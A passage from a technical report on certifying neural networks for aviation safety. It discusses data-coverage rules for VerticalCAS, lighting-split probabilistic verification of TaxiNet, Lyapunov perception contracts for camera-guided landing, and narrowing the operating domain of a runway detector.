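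The researchers also removed encounters in which the aircraft were too far apart in height to come into conflict in the time available, given a maximum climb or descent rate of 3,200 feet per minute. With 10 seconds left, only height differences up to about 633 feet matter. They removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart as well. These two rules cut the space by 60.2%, to 76,416 cells.

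The 1.97 million rows in the team's existing data reached only 2,001 of those cells, or 2.62%. They had reached 6,455 cells before the cut, so the rules removed more than two thirds of the covered cells. The study's most useful finding is that a very large set of tests can cover almost none of a domain if the tests weren't designed for coverage. The procedure also produces a list of what is missing.

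The reduction may discard safety-relevant combinations, although Stefani and colleagues state that it does not. The largest cut, from 55 million cells to 192,000, assumes that the other aircraft flies level, so it leaves out encounters in which that aircraft climbs or descends. The rule about aircraft moving apart is also doubtful, because the system under test can change what the pilot does. For example, a safety case should include the cell in which one aircraft is 150 feet below another and descending. If the system wrongly advised a climb at 1,500 feet per minute, the two would be at the same height about six seconds after the climb began.

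A cell counts as covered once it contains a single data point. Stefani and colleagues note that this shows someone tested the region, not that the network behaves correctly throughout it. For VerticalCAS, a verifier could check the network's behavior throughout each cell, because each cell is already a set it can accept. At one second each, the 76,416 queries would take about 21 hours.

This shortcut does not work for camera systems. A cell such as "visibility between 200 and 300 metres, sun between 10 and 20 degrees above the horizon" does not define a set of images until someone specifies a scene and an image model. Under the DLR rule, one photograph taken in those conditions fills the cell, although the cell also includes every other street under the same conditions.

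Merging parameters is riskier for images too. Rain and snow falling at the same rate in millimetres per hour look very different, so a single precipitation parameter could hide the difference. The researchers recommend checking merged parameters for such effects, but their example had too few inputs to need the step. Their method also excludes categorical parameters with no natural order, which would rule out many kinds of road surface.

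EASA and the aerospace company Collins had proposed a similar check in 2023 in ForMuLA, a report on formal methods for machine learning. Its example is a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last. As Stefani and colleagues describe it, the check divides the domain into subspaces and tests whether each holds enough examples. EASA and Collins demonstrated this on only two categories, the mission pattern and the operating environment, and judged the result by looking at the distribution. They did not specify how fine the subspaces should be.

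Collins contributed the bearing network to the competition with three kinds of property. The first requires the estimate to stay stable when between 2 and 16 sensor values change by 5% to 40%. The second requires it to move in the right direction as readings shift. The third requires it to lie in a given range whenever the inputs lie in stated ranges. Because the inputs have a physical meaning, this third kind is very close to a safety requirement and needs no image model. Even so, EASA names the scalability of the tools as the main open challenge.

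### Treating bright and dark separately

Another approach is to measure the network's errors in each condition instead of trying to cover the condition with a set of images. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* for TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental network for keeping an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. They split its dataset into bright and dark pictures. The network classified the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright pictures and 53.87% of the dark ones.

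For each lighting condition, the researchers counted how often the network reported each position and heading, given the aircraft's actual position and heading. They combined these frequencies with models of the controller and of the aircraft's movement to form a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present state. They used the chain to calculate the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centre line.

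The table gives the highest probability over two periods of 20 time steps each, assuming at least a 90% probability that the aircraft starts on the centre line and correctly aligned.

| Lighting in the two periods | Probability of leaving the safe area |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| All pictures pooled | 0.307 |

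The pooled figure is ten times too pessimistic for a bright day and far too optimistic for a dark one. A developer who reported only the average over the domain would hide the poorer performance on dark days, the condition that matters most.

Watson and colleagues also deal with conditions that change in an unknown order. They look for a limit on the starting states that still holds at the end of every period, and for an upper bound ε on the probability of failure in any period that starts within that limit. The probability of failure over k periods is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, whatever the order of the conditions. With ε = 0.01 and ten periods, this bound is about 9.6%.

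This covers bright conditions following dark ones, but not darkness and rain at the same time, which would need its own dataset. The number of datasets therefore grows with the number of combined conditions. However, the method scales to networks of any size because it only runs them. The preparatory calculations for TaxiNet took about 80 seconds.

Its guarantee is weaker than a proof over images. The calculation treats the frequencies counted in the dataset as the true probabilities. It also draws a new error independently at every time step, although consecutive camera images are nearly identical. Errors, such as those caused by a shadow, will therefore probably persist and push the aircraft further off course than independent errors would. Splitting images into two groups by brightness also puts dusk images in one group or the other, although the network may behave differently on them.

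### Shrinking the domain to what is proved

The remaining reply is to accept that the system will fail in some conditions and remove those conditions from the domain. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) automates this for an aircraft that lands by camera. A neural network finds key points on the runway, and the system calculates the aircraft's position from them and steers along a 3-degree slope from 2.3 km away. The aircraft must converge to within 3.6 metres of this path.

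The method needs a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to each state of the aircraft. The number is small near the intended path, and if it keeps falling whenever the aircraft is away from the path, the aircraft must converge to it.

1. Sample positions and environmental conditions, run the vision system, and fit a ball around its estimates for each position. This ball is the perception contract.
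2. Use the bounding tool CROWN to check whether the Lyapunov function falls for every estimate inside the ball.
3. If it does not, shrink the range of conditions towards a normal one, such as full daylight without snow, fit a smaller ball and check again.

The result is a controller with a contract and the range of conditions under which the contract holds. In one experiment with simulated images, the initial range covered ambient light brightness and sun angle. In another, with Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare, it covered brightness and snow.

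This approach has the advantage of giving the engineer the boundary of its coverage, not only a proof for one range. However, the boundaries that Li and colleagues found are irregular and non-convex, so a pilot could not apply them as a simple rule such as "do not use below this brightness". The aircraft would have to measure both the light and the sun's angle and look up the combination. Brightness and snow also appear as settings between 0 and 1.2, not in lux or centimetres, so they have the same unit problem as learned sets.

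The proof is also partly statistical. A valid contract must contain every estimate the vision system can give, but the algorithm ensures only that it contains a chosen fraction of them, with a chosen confidence. The sample size comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to lie from the true average. Keeping the error in that fraction within 0.01 with 99.9% confidence takes about 34,500 samples. If the chosen fraction is 99%, one estimate in a hundred may fall outside the ball, and the convergence argument does not apply when one does.

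Narrowing the domain works best when another system can take over. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, show this with a runway detector at the autonomous-aviation company Xwing. Their hazard analysis allowed one failure in 10,000 approaches. They sampled the domain along two dimensions, approach angle and distance to the runway, and estimated a failure probability of 5.8 in 1,000, 58 times the limit. They deliberately stopped the search after 33 steps to illustrate what a developer could do next.

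One of their suggestions is to switch the detector on only within 2 nautical miles of the runway. Beyond that distance, satellite navigation or the airport's landing beacons would have to guide the aircraft without the detector. This would remove the long-range failures from the detector's domain, but the hazard analysis would still have to cover that part of the approach by placing requirements on the other systems.
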